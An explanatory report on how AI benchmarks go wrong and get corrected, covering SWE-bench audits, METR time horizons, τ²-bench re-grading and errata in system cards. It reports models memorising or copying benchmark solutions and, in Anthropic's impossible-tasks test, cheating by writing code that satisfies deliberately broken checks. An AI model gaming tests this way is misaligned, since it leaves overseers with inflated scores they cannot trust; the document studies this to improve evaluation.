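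About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500, are flawed. If they were all impossible, no model could legitimately score above 84%, so the leading models were close to that limit.

OpenAI also found that models remembered the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that was not specified in the bug report, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have introduced it.

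OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini reproduced parts of a task's description and the exact fix when given only the task's identifier. GPT-5 had the solutions while it asked the questions and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks, and staff reviewed the examples it published. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

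Memorisation made the narrow tests worse. A model that doesn't know the required function name can pass only by guessing it, while one that has seen the original fix can recall it. Exposure to the benchmark therefore raises scores on these items. OpenAI could have repaired the tests, but models that had memorised the solutions could still have reproduced them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI.

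Epoch AI, however, was still updating its version of the test in March, according to the changelog in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch cuts off network access and deletes the later code history so that models can't look up a fix, but they could still reproduce one from their training data.

### The replacement was no better

OpenAI's public recommendation of SWE-bench Pro lasted less than five months. VentureBeat reported that the data company Datacurve had audited SWE-bench Pro and found that the test's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the runs reviewed. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it was launching a rival test, DeepSWE. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reached a similar conclusion. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates that paper to 8 July 2026.

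An automated filter first flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents then examined these in depth, and a researcher made the final call, counting 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. In a separate review, software engineers, five per task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped Pro because some models were copying solutions from the projects' code history.

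The scores also look suspicious. In eight months, the best result on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. Each review cleared less than 80.3% of the tasks, so models must have passed some broken ones. Overly lenient tests explain part of this, but they were the main fault in at most 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, too few to account for the difference. Models must also have passed tasks with hidden or misleading requirements, whether by guessing well, remembering solutions or copying them.

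Scale AI had made some repairs to *SWE-Bench Pro* before either audit. A note on the benchmark's repository page, dated 9 February, describes removing outdated checks, including some that required the year to be 2025. Scale Labs' leaderboard page for *SWE-Bench Pro* was still up in October 2026. It presented the benchmark as a remedy for unreliable testing and mentioned neither audit. Scale does not appear to have replied publicly to the audits.

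The problem affects more than software companies choosing a coding assistant. The Center for AI Safety also moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the move was partly meant to ground discussions of AI safety.

OpenAI found 30% of tasks broken in Pro and 16% in Verified, but it examined only 138 tasks in Verified, so 16% is a minimum and the figures don't show that Pro is twice as bad. The episode still weakens the argument that withdrawing a flawed test does little harm, because users of Verified gave up a test whose faults had become public for one whose faults nobody had yet counted.

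### Why auditing only failures inflates scores

The audit of Verified covered only tasks that a model often failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject good solutions, but it can't find tests that accept bad ones, because the model appears to succeed on those tasks.

Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks. The tests wrongly rejected 40 of its solutions and wrongly accepted another 40. These errors cancel out, so its score of 80% is correct. An auditor who reviews only the 100 failures finds the 40 good solutions and marks them as passes, which raises the score to 88%, 8 points too high. Deleting those 40 tasks instead would raise it to 87% (400 of 460).

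Auditing only the tasks that one model failed can also favor that model. If auditors look only at the tasks that o3 failed and delete the bad ones, o3 loses few passes, but a rival that solved some of those tasks loses credit for them, even if its solutions were good.

The bias is more serious the more often a test passes wrong answers. FrontierMath problems are designed so that the chance of guessing the answer is below 1%, which makes undeserved passes rare, so most of the rise in its scores after the correction was probably real. Software tests are much easier to pass with an incomplete solution. In the Pro audit, OpenAI did look for lenient tests, and the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

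An auditor can remove most of the bias by reviewing a random sample of passes as carefully as the failures. On a refusal test, passes deserve even more attention than failures because undeserved passes give false reassurance.

### A repair can fail

Rewriting an item doesn't guarantee a better one. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews 14 studies of automated checking and repair, most of them from education. In one, Balepur and colleagues had three language models rewrite questions from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, using a list of detected flaws as feedback. Before the rewriting, 97% of the questions had at least two flaws, and afterwards 64% to 68% still did.

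These are flaws in how a question is written, such as a correct option that stands out as the longest, and they don't necessarily make the answer key wrong. The software that detected them also agreed only moderately with human judges. People should still check the output of such a process before it replaces a published test.

Repairing a question may also change what it tests. In another study in the review, a model revised 20 economics questions. Expert reviewers found 17 free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content. A third study compared 36 questions before and after revision. Ten outside evaluators saw no significant overall improvement, while four of the study's own authors preferred the revised versions. The authors had trained together on the rating scale, which may explain part of the difference, but the difference is still a good reason to have someone other than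 the repairer judge a repair.

Deleting bad questions is simpler, but it can change the results. Moore and Diana report that filtering out badly written questions changed the rankings of models more than deleting questions at random did. The bad questions may have distorted the rankings, or they may have covered different subjects or been easier than the rest, in which case the shorter test measures something slightly different.

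### Why maintainers leave flaws in place

Fixing a benchmark is expensive. Builders often spend months on the tasks, and after a major change they have to pay to rerun every model on the leaderboard. Funders and journals also tend to reward creating a new benchmark more than maintaining an old one.

Marten's less flattering explanation is that builders want the leading AI companies to adopt their test, so they don't want to point out its flaws. Marten also says the companies want a single number that they can compare with a competitor's, which is harder when a test has several versions. San Joaquin and colleagues add that a developer has little reason to retire a test on which its own model leads, because a change could invalidate the developer's earlier claims. They also note that no regulator requires anyone to check whether an old benchmark still works.

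These are observations by people who know the field, and neither source measures how often such motives determine what happens to a flawed test. Epoch and OpenAI are clear exceptions. Epoch announced that 42% of its best-known test had been wrong, and OpenAI withdrew a benchmark it had created and later one it had recommended. Critics of a test have incentives too, as the launch of DeepSWE shows.

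Maintainers are probably more reluctant to make corrections that lower scores than ones that raise them. Epoch's repairs raised every model's score, so no developer had cause to complain. Maintainers who tighten a lenient test have to tell developers that their past results were too good, so lenient refusal tests may stay uncorrected for longer than strict ones.

### A decision rule

Once maintainers have good evidence of a serious flaw, they should warn readers, even if they haven't finished an audit. Epoch warned readers a month before it released version 2. Whether maintainers should then keep, correct or withdraw the test depends mostly on five facts.

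| | Keep | Correct | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flawed items | Too small to change the comparisons people make | Large enough to change a conclusion | So large that too few sound items remain |
| Best scores | Well below 1 − r | Close to 1 − r | Close to 100% even after repair |
| Leaked answers | None known | Confined to items that maintainers can replace | Widespread |
| Correct answer | Qualified people disagree about it | Experts can establish it | The question no longer matters |
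| Main use of the scores | Long-term trends | Current comparisons and release decisions | Claims that the test can't support |

If these facts support different decisions, widespread leaks should usually matter most, because correcting a test doesn't remove its answers from a model's memory. How the scores are used should matter next. A researcher who tracks progress can tolerate a constant error of a few points, but a developer who compares a score with a danger threshold needs the correction, even if the new scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

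Maintainers should publish results on both versions when the correction could change how people interpret a well-known trend or an earlier decision based on the old version. They need to run at least some models on both versions, or readers can't separate the effect of the correction from progress in the models. *DeepSWE v1.1*, for example, changed how agents were run and graded and removed some unreliable tests, and its page lets readers switch between the old and new results. The pass rates and the order of the models hardly changed, so users of the first version learned that their conclusions still held.

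When the two versions disagree and nobody has established which is right, a developer making a safety decision should act on the more worrying score.

Anyone who withdraws a test should audit any replacement before recommending it, and the audit should cover a sample of the items that models pass. If no sound replacement exists, it is better to report that the ability is currently unmeasured than to move everyone to an unchecked test.

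## How can scores stay comparable after a correction?

After maintainers correct a test, its old and new scores come from different versions. Readers can still compare them if they know which version produced each score and if someone has run enough models on both versions to measure how the correction changed scores. Labelling scores with a version takes little effort, but rerunning old models can be expensive, and it is impossible once developers have switched those models off.

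### A version number in two parts

Inspect is open-source evaluation software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Inspect Evals is a library of more than 200 tests that run on it. The library's *Task Versioning* rules give every test a version with a number and a letter, such as 3-A.

In a version such as 3-D, the number rises when a change could give the same model a different score. These changes include bug fixes that affect results, new scoring logic, and edits to the items, the prompt or any setting that influences the model. The letter advances when a change affects how people start the test. For example, if a programmer renames the option `max_toks` to `max_tokens`, old commands stop working but scores stay the same, so 3-D becomes 3-E. Contributors must record every new version in the test's changelog.

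A renamed option changes only the letter in the version label, so a new number always deserves attention. But the number doesn't show how large the effect is. Scores on version 4 might differ from those on version 3 by a tenth of a point or by thirty points.

The Inspect Evals library has its own version, which is easy to confuse with the version of a test. Its *Versioning and Changelog Policy* adopts semantic versioning, a software convention that uses three numbers to track major changes, minor changes and patches. A repair to a grader counts as a patch, the smallest kind of change, even though it may alter every score on a test. Programmers can use the library's version to judge whether their code will still run, but anyone comparing scores needs the version of the test.

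### How much of a gain comes from the test?

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses MLE-bench, a test in which agents enter machine-learning competitions, to explain the problem. An evaluator runs GPT-4o on version 3 of the test, updates the library and then runs GPT-5 on version 4. In the paper's illustrative scores, GPT-4o gets 0.909 and GPT-5 gets 0.955, an apparent gain of 0.046. But version 4 raised the time limit for each item to six minutes, which could help any model.

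To find out how much the change in the test contributed, the evaluator needs at least one of the two missing scores:

| | Version 3 | Version 4 | Effect of the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.920 | +0.011 |
| GPT-5 | 0.940 | 0.955 | +0.015 |
| GPT-5's lead | 0.031 | 0.035 | |

The apparent gain is the difference between the models on version 4 plus the effect of the new version on the older model:

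(0.955 − 0.920) + (0.920 − 0.909) = 0.035 + 0.011 = 0.046

So 0.035 comes from the model and 0.011 from the test. The evaluator could also compare the models on version 3, in which case 0.031 comes from the model and 0.015 from the test. The results differ because GPT-5 gained slightly more from the new version than GPT-4o did. Both calculations are correct, so an evaluator who publishes a split should state which version it uses. The current version is usually the better choice because future models will be tested on it too.

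All of these differences could be chance. Inspect Evals advises treating differences within about two standard errors as noise, and the standard errors here range from 0.044 to 0.07. The two original scores correspond to 20 and 21 successes out of 22 competitions, so the apparent gain would be a single competition. If the models' results were independent, an evaluator would need about 380 competitions to distinguish a gap of 0.035 from chance. This test has only 22, so lengthening it would improve the comparison more than a careful split would.

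### Backfilling and freezing

Evaluators can get the missing scores by rerunning older models on the new version (*backfilling*), which produced GPT-4o's 0.920, or by testing the new model on the old version (*freezing*), which produced GPT-5's 0.940.

Suppose a leaderboard has 30 models and its maintainers add one a month. If they backfill, they have to run the corrected test on all 30 models at once, but they can then stop using the old version. If they freeze the old version, they run no extra tests at first, but they keep testing new models with a version they know is flawed. If they also want corrected scores for the new models, they must test each one twice, and after 30 months they will have run as many extra tests as backfilling would have required.

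Freezing the old test also works only if the snapshot includes the data and software that the test would otherwise download. MLE-bench moved to version 3 because one competition had become unavailable and had to be skipped, so a new run of the previous version would be incomplete.

A correction can also push a model over a danger threshold. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50%, and a correction raises every model's score by 10 points. A model that used to score 45% now crosses the threshold without having become more dangerous. The developer should reset the threshold on its original basis. If 50% was the score of human experts, for instance, the new threshold should be the experts' score after their answers are re-graded with the corrected key. Until then, the developer should keep the threshold at 50%, because the error may have been hiding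 a real danger.

### Reuse, re-grade or re-run

Backfilling is cheaper if maintainers redo only the results that a correction affects. At Terminal-Bench, they give each task its own semantic version, and the size of the change determines what they do with existing runs:

| Change to a task | Meaning | Existing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | No meaningful effect on scores | Reuse the results |
| Minor | New grading code, if the grader and the agent run in separate containers | Re-grade the saved output |
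| Major | A significant change to the agent's environment | Run the agents again |

The condition about separate containers (sealed-off software environments) matters because an agent can see and use a grader that shares its container. Changing such a grader may change how agents behave, so re-grading the old output isn't enough.

Maintainers can often reuse most runs after a correction. Suppose 20 models have each attempted 100 tasks five times, for a total of 10,000 runs. If a new release changes the graders of ten tasks and the environments of four others, the maintainers re-grade 1,000 runs, repeat 400 and reuse the remaining 8,600. The benchmark's version number follows the largest change to any task, so this would be a major release. Each leaderboard belongs to one release.

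The weak point is that someone has to judge whether a change is a patch, meaning that it won't meaningfully affect scores. Maintainers who want to avoid the cost of new runs have a reason to decide that it is. Inspect Evals has a stricter rule, which treats any change to a prompt as a threat to comparability. A reasonable compromise is to run two or three models on the patched task before reusing the old results for the others.

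Reusing old runs also mixes them with new ones in the same leaderboard row. If a company has changed a model but kept its name, the row combines results from two different models. Maintainers can reduce this risk by recording the date of every run.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had to backfill a much more prominent measurement in January 2026: the "time horizon" of AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR prioritises these measurements when people are using them to assess risks from autonomous AI.

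Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, up from 170 in Time Horizon 1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, graders had errors or models could easily exploit a loophole. Only 102 tasks, fewer than half of the new set, were unchanged. For 13 of the updated tasks, METR changed only the estimate of how long a human needs. This kind of change requires only a new calculation, without new runs or re-grading, so it doesn't fit any row in Terminal-Bench's scheme.

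METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. It left out the others because they were no longer available, would have needed major changes to the software that gives them tools, or had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. Before o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 were withdrawn, METR had tested them on the new tasks using its old software. Maintainers who know that a correction is coming should likewise test any model close to retirement on the new tasks.

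The new tasks raised some models' horizons and lowered others'. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times as long as the GPT-4 version's to 59 times as long. Testing just one old model on both versions would therefore have been misleading. Maintainers who can't retest every old model on the new version should choose a few that range from weak to strong.

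A reader who mixed the versions could draw the wrong conclusion about recent models too. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, 2.3 times GPT-5's old figure of 138. But GPT-5 has 214 minutes on the new tasks, so Opus's real lead is a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 1.55 comes from the test. (Time horizons are ratios, so the two parts multiply instead of adding up.)

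#### Separating the tasks from the software

METR had also replaced Vivaria, its own harness, with Inspect. To separate the effects, it ran five models in both harnesses on the old tasks and three on the new ones. For OpenAI's o3, this gave all four combinations:

| o3's time horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

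Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks, but the harness made a difference of only 3% on the new ones. Much of the 17% may be noise, because the top of each confidence interval is more than 2.5 times the bottom. But METR also compared the harnesses task by task, which can reveal smaller effects, and found that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better in Vivaria on the old tasks. METR concluded that the harness explained a relatively small share of the overall change. That is probably right for the trend, but the harness may still matter for a particular model.

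#### The effect on the trend

The revision also changed the estimated rate of AI progress, which many people judge by time horizons. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days, which raised the implied annual growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The trend became steeper because the revision lowered the estimated horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones.

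Part of the difference may arise because METR re-estimated only some of the models. METR thinks the new tasks probably also have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better overall. Each doubling time depends on a particular mix of tasks, and neither is an error.

The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, at about 196 days in both versions. This is less reassuring than it looks, because METR had no new estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it joined their old ones to the new estimates for later models. METR rightly described the result as a hybrid trend, since it combines two tests.

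### When the error is in the analysis

In March 2026, METR described a mistake in how it had calculated time horizons. The tasks, the runs and the grades were all unaffected. METR models a model's chance of completing a task as

P(pass) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. As before, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The calculation that estimated h and β contained a penalty for large values of β, a common technique called regularisation. It made all the curves too shallow.

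A curve that is too shallow overestimates a strong model's horizon. Suppose a model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and the test contains few longer ones. The point where success falls to 50% then has to be extrapolated from the curve, which puts it at 12.7 hours with β = 1.2 and 16 hours with β = 1. For a weak model, the same mistake tends to shorten the horizon, so the error exaggerated the difference between old and new models.

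METR corrected the calculation on 3 March, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction is small compared with the general uncertainty in these estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A known error should still be corrected when the interval is wide, especially if it shifts the estimates for the strongest models in the same direction.

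METR listed the correction in the dated log on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but kept the name Time Horizon 1.1. A figure copied from the page in February and one copied in April can therefore have the same version name but come from different calculations. Under the Inspect Evals rule for tests, a change like this would have required a new version number. Readers who cite a time horizon should give the date as well as the version.

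Horizons also depend on the choice of curve and tasks. In the same March note, METR tried several plausible curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Both results are within the original confidence interval, and METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve.

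*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculates the time horizons of 26 models from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A model can therefore go from 3 to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If maintainers replace many tasks in the 2-to-30-minute range, even a slight change in a model's success rate could move its horizon substantially.

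The trend is less sensitive to such choices than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 shortened the post-2023 doubling time by about 21%, which supports METR's view that the choice of tasks matters most. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

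#### The next version

Time Horizon 1.1 soon lacked hard enough tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score them.

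Scores are harder to keep comparable when people assign them. Maintainers can store old grading code and run it again later, but researchers' standards may shift as they see better work. Maintainers can check for this by mixing a sample of old submissions, unlabelled, with the new ones to be scored. If the old submissions get lower marks than before, the standard has risen.

The Newsroom America article also shows how easily readers lose track of versions. It attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, where the figure was seven months. Four months is close to the post-2023 estimate from Time Horizon 1.1.

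### A re-grade is a new measurement

Re-grading keeps a model's answers fixed, which seems to make it safer than running the model again. For agents, it can involve more than comparing a saved answer with a new key. To re-grade a run on τ²-bench, the customer-service test, the software rebuilds the environment, repeats the agent's recorded actions and checks the outcome. The result therefore depends on whether the new code can correctly interpret the file from the old run.

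Liu re-graded public τ²-bench files with four versions of the software. By varying the grading code and the task data separately, Liu could tell which had changed a score. The benchmark's banking, airline and telecom sections each had a different problem.

The maintainers had announced the banking correction, which lifted gemini-3-flash to a tie for fifth, and had predicted that scores would almost always rise. All of the score changes came from the grading code. The correction reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among the 17 leaderboard entries. A correction that only raises scores can still change a ranking, because some models gain more than others.

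The airline changes were the ones the maintainers listed without a warning about comparability. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 old runs from four files, 77 grades changed, some to pass and others to fail. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and gpt-4.1-mini and claude-3-7-sonnet swapped places. Comparing a re-graded file with one that still had its old grades would have made part of this effect look like a difference between the models.

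The telecom scores were wrong. Some telecom runs use a "solo mode", in which the agent works without a simulated customer and operates the customer's tools itself. The re-grading software detected this mode by the name of one agent. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the software rebuilt their environments without the customer's tools, and every attempt to repeat an action with those tools failed. The software printed a warning each time but continued, and it produced scores 59 to 82 points lower than the originals, with the largest drop from 0.99 to 0.17.

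One of the agent's files had the expected name and kept its original score, which confirmed the cause. An outside contributor wrote a fix, but the maintainers had not adopted it by 3 November 2026. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a mistake like this would make a highly capable model look almost harmless, and someone who read only the final score would have no reason to suspect an error.

### Pinned graders and before-and-after tables

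Liu recommends publishing every score with the exact versions of the grader and task data that produced it, a practice known as pinning. Anyone who re-grades old runs should also publish a table of the scores before and after, as the τ²-bench maintainers did for banking. The table lets readers see the effect of a correction without examining the records themselves. Liu found similar mistakes on the HAL leaderboard by examining records, which was possible only because its maintainers had released them.

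The table should count changes in each direction as well as the net effect. If 40 runs change from fail to pass and 40 from pass to fail, a model's score stays the same, but the test now rewards different behaviour. A row for each model could look like this invented example:

| Model | Old grader | New grader | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Not re-graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 65% | 5 | 2 | 0 |
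| B | 60% | 66% | 6 | 0 | 1 |

With 100 runs per model, both models improve, but B overtakes A. The last column keeps a missing file from being mistaken for a failure or an unchanged result.

Before applying a new grader, maintainers should run the old one on the saved files and check that it reproduces the published scores. If it doesn't, the files are incomplete or something else in the software has changed, and maintainers won't be able to isolate the new grader's effect. Liu did a related check by re-grading Claude Opus 4.5's banking runs with version 1.0.1 of the τ²-bench software, and got exactly the official score of 24.74%.

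The software should also stop when too many repeated actions produce different results from the original run. In the telecom case, even a generous limit would have prevented the false scores, because every action with a customer's tool failed. A contributor has proposed an optional limit of this kind for τ²-bench.

Sometimes a test changes too much for old answers to be re-graded, and running every old model again costs too much. For version 2.0.0 of τ²-bench, the maintainers put the old and new results on separate tabs of the leaderboard, with a warning that they are not comparable. Readers can still compare models within each version, and testing a few models on both would show roughly how the two scales relate.

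## What should a notice of a flaw say, and where should it appear?

A before-and-after table shows how far a correction moved each score, but it doesn't explain what was wrong, and some readers may never see it. Readers also need an *erratum*, a dated notice that states an error and its effect, even when the maintainers leave the test unchanged.

### What readers need to know

Someone who reads an erratum usually has a practical question, such as whether to correct a figure in a paper or reconsider the release of a model. The notice should contain seven pieces of information:

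| The notice gives | The reader can then |
|---|---|
| What was wrong | Check other tests for the same fault |
| When the error began | Tell whether their own copy or run has it |
| Which results it affects | Keep using the others |
| Old and new values | Recognise the wrong figure wherever someone has copied it |
| Whether the conclusion changes | Decide whether to act |
| Who found the error | Ask that person for the evidence |
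| What remains unfixed | Avoid trusting the rest too soon |

Readers need the old value to find the error in their own notes, though maintainers may think it unnecessary once they have published the new one. Working out how the error affects the conclusion takes the most work, because someone has to reread every sentence that relied on the wrong number.

Suppose the maintainers of HomeSafe-200, an invented public test, count how often a model declines 200 dangerous requests about household chemicals. They learn that one request is harmless and decide to keep it. Their notice could read:

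> **16 November 2026: Item 143 is wrong, and we are keeping it in version 1.** Item 143 asks how to store two cleaning products together. We treated it as a dangerous request, but the products don't react with each other, so answering it does no harm. The error dates from version 1.0 (3 March 2026) and changes any score by at most half a percentage point. Without this item, Model A's score rises from 96.5% to 97.0%, and Model B's stays at 97.0%. We had reported that B declined more dangerous requests than A, but they tie. No other ranking changes. Ilse Brandt, a chemist who uses the test, reported the error on 9 November. We are leaving the item in version 1 so that new scores remain comparable with old ones, and we will publish every score with and without it. We have rechecked the other 39 items about storage, but not the remaining 160.

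People whose models don't appear in the notice can use the half-point limit to tell at once whether the error could matter to them, and the item number to recalculate their own scores.

### A corrected table with an uncorrected caption

Anthropic issues a long report called a system card with each of its models, and several of these cards open with a changelog. The most important correction in these changelogs concerns a safety test in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

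In the Claude Code Impossible Tasks test, Anthropic gave models programming tasks that it had made unsolvable, for instance by planting a bug in the checks that the code had to pass. A model could report the problem or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer that the checks required. Anthropic measured how often each model cheated, with and without an instruction to speak up if a task was unreasonable.

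The card originally reported that, with the instruction, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 10%. The correct figures were 19% and 7%. Anthropic published them on 5 August 2025 in the *System Card Addendum* (2025) for its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, but didn't correct the original card until 2 September, so readers of the original saw the wrong figures for four more weeks.

The changelog entry names the test, mentions the earlier publication and points to a footnote with the old and new values. The footnote doesn't explain what the error was. It adds that the test's other figures changed slightly because of a larger sample, but doesn't give their old values.

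The bigger problem is the caption under the corrected table. It still says that Opus 4 "performed best" when given the instruction and may be easier to steer than Sonnet 4. It also says the instruction reduced cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4. The corrected table shows the opposite ranking, with Opus 4's rate falling from 51% to 19%, a factor of 2.7, and Sonnet 4's from 51% to 7%, a factor of 7.3.

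The corrected figures still show both models doing far better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated 80% of the time even with the instruction. But Opus 4 cheated almost four times as often as Anthropic had reported, so the original figure was falsely reassuring. A developer who had chosen Opus 4 over Sonnet 4 because of the original figures needed to know that the comparison had reversed, but could learn from the changelog only that Anthropic had fixed incorrect numbers.

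### Better notices for smaller errors

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has much fuller entries, although the errors were tiny. Several concern cheating that Anthropic's first check missed. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web, an improved check flagged three more answers that a single agent had reached by unintended means. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

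For a team of agents, the improved check flagged 11 answers. This time Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran those problems. The agents still solved eight of them, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Anthropic therefore treated the single agent more strictly than the team. If Anthropic had rerun the three problems, the single agent might well have solved one or two of them legitimately. The difference is at most a quarter of a point, which readers can work out only because the changelog describes both methods. Anthropic also discloses in the entry that it rechecked only the best single-agent configuration. The card's results for other configurations, which show how the score grows with computing effort, may still include leaked answers.

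Another entry records a change to the wording of a safety commitment. The card had said that Anthropic would write sabotage risk reports for "all future models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic changed this to "all future frontier models", explaining that the new wording matches the original commitment. The added word could exempt some models. Because the entry gives both versions, readers can judge the change for themselves.

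### Entries that leave readers guessing

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it a day later. In one correction entry, the company says it removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview because it came from Opus 4.6. The entry gives the section and the true source, but not the quotation. Someone who had copied a quotation from that section would need both versions of the card to check whether it was the one removed.

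Another entry is vaguer. Eleos AI Research, an outside group, had assessed the model's welfare, and Anthropic corrected its summary of the findings to match the latest version of the group's report. The changelog includes neither the old findings nor the new ones, so readers can't tell whether the assessment became more or less favourable.

The corrected card also contains a graph that appears to be mislabelled. Anthropic asked models about things that don't exist, such as made-up theories, and the graph's caption calls the results their "dishonesty rate". Mythos Preview has the highest value, 80%, yet the text below says that it was the most likely to push back on false premises. A reader asked publicly whether the graph actually showed honesty, and raised a similar question about a graph of hallucinations two pages later. The changelog of 8 April mentions neither graph.

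The same reader had uploaded the card to Opus 4.6 and asked it to look for problems in the graphs. It flagged the dishonesty graph first. Developers could run this check before publication, but someone would have to sort out the false alarms.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally had a graph of scores on the public test items of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, and said that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training items. The training data had also included the public test items. Anthropic explained the mistake and substituted scores on items it had not trained on, but the changelog doesn't give the old scores, which would have shown how much difference this made.

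Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally described the risk from misalignment as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the detailed assessment. Anthropic changed the summary and gave the mismatch as the reason, which tells readers that its assessment of the model hadn't changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 has a single entry, which replaces "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes.)

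| Card | What Anthropic changed | Old and new versions? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Cheating rates with the instruction | Yes, in a footnote | An unspecified error |
| Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-1 graph | No | It showed scores on public test items |
| Opus 4.6 | Score on MMMU-Pro, a test with images | Yes | None |
| Opus 4.6 | Scores on HLE and BrowseComp | Yes | Better detection of cheating |
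| Mythos Preview | Misattributed quotation | No | It came from another model |
| Mythos Preview | Findings on model welfare | No | A newer version of the outside report |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Misalignment risk in the summary | Yes | Mismatch with the detailed assessment |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Description of grading on BenchCAD | No | The published runs didn't use the new grading |
| Opus 4.8 | Token limit | Yes | None |

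The choice of verb matters too. On 10 April, Anthropic revised its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview to "clarify" that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. Anyone who had taken the first version to mean the whole system had overestimated how much was tested. "Corrected" would have been a better word because it signals that readers should reconsider their conclusions.

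A change in the product needs its own label. Anthropic changed some of Fable 5's safeguards after release and rewrote the card to match. The changelog makes clear that the old description was accurate when written.

None of these entries includes a prediction of how scores will move. Sierra, the company that maintains τ²-bench, included one in its banking correction, which gave outsiders such as Liu a specific claim to check. Its notes on the airline tasks lacked a warning about comparability and were much less helpful. Notices from both companies vary in quality, and a fixed template would probably help.

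### HAL's notices and its unchanged numbers

The maintainers of HAL, the public leaderboard for agents, faced a harder case because two of the errors affected large amounts of archived data. One error doubled the calculated cost of some runs. HAL's software reaches some models through a wrapper, a layer of code around the code that contacts the model. The log then contains two entries for each call, one for each layer, and HAL added up both.

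Liu found that the recorded usage was exactly double the true amount in 70 of the 134 runs with logs, and correct in 46. Whether it was correct depended on the agent and the company hosting the model. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the recorded cost was correct in all ten runs of the simplest agent, but about double the true cost in most runs of the other two agents.

Liu could match 94 rows of the HAL leaderboard to archived logs, and 44 of them had doubled costs. Doubling every cost would have kept comparisons between agents fair, but doubling only some can reverse them. For example, if an agent that costs $50 to run is listed at $100 and another is correctly listed at $80, a reader looking for the cheaper agent would choose the wrong one.

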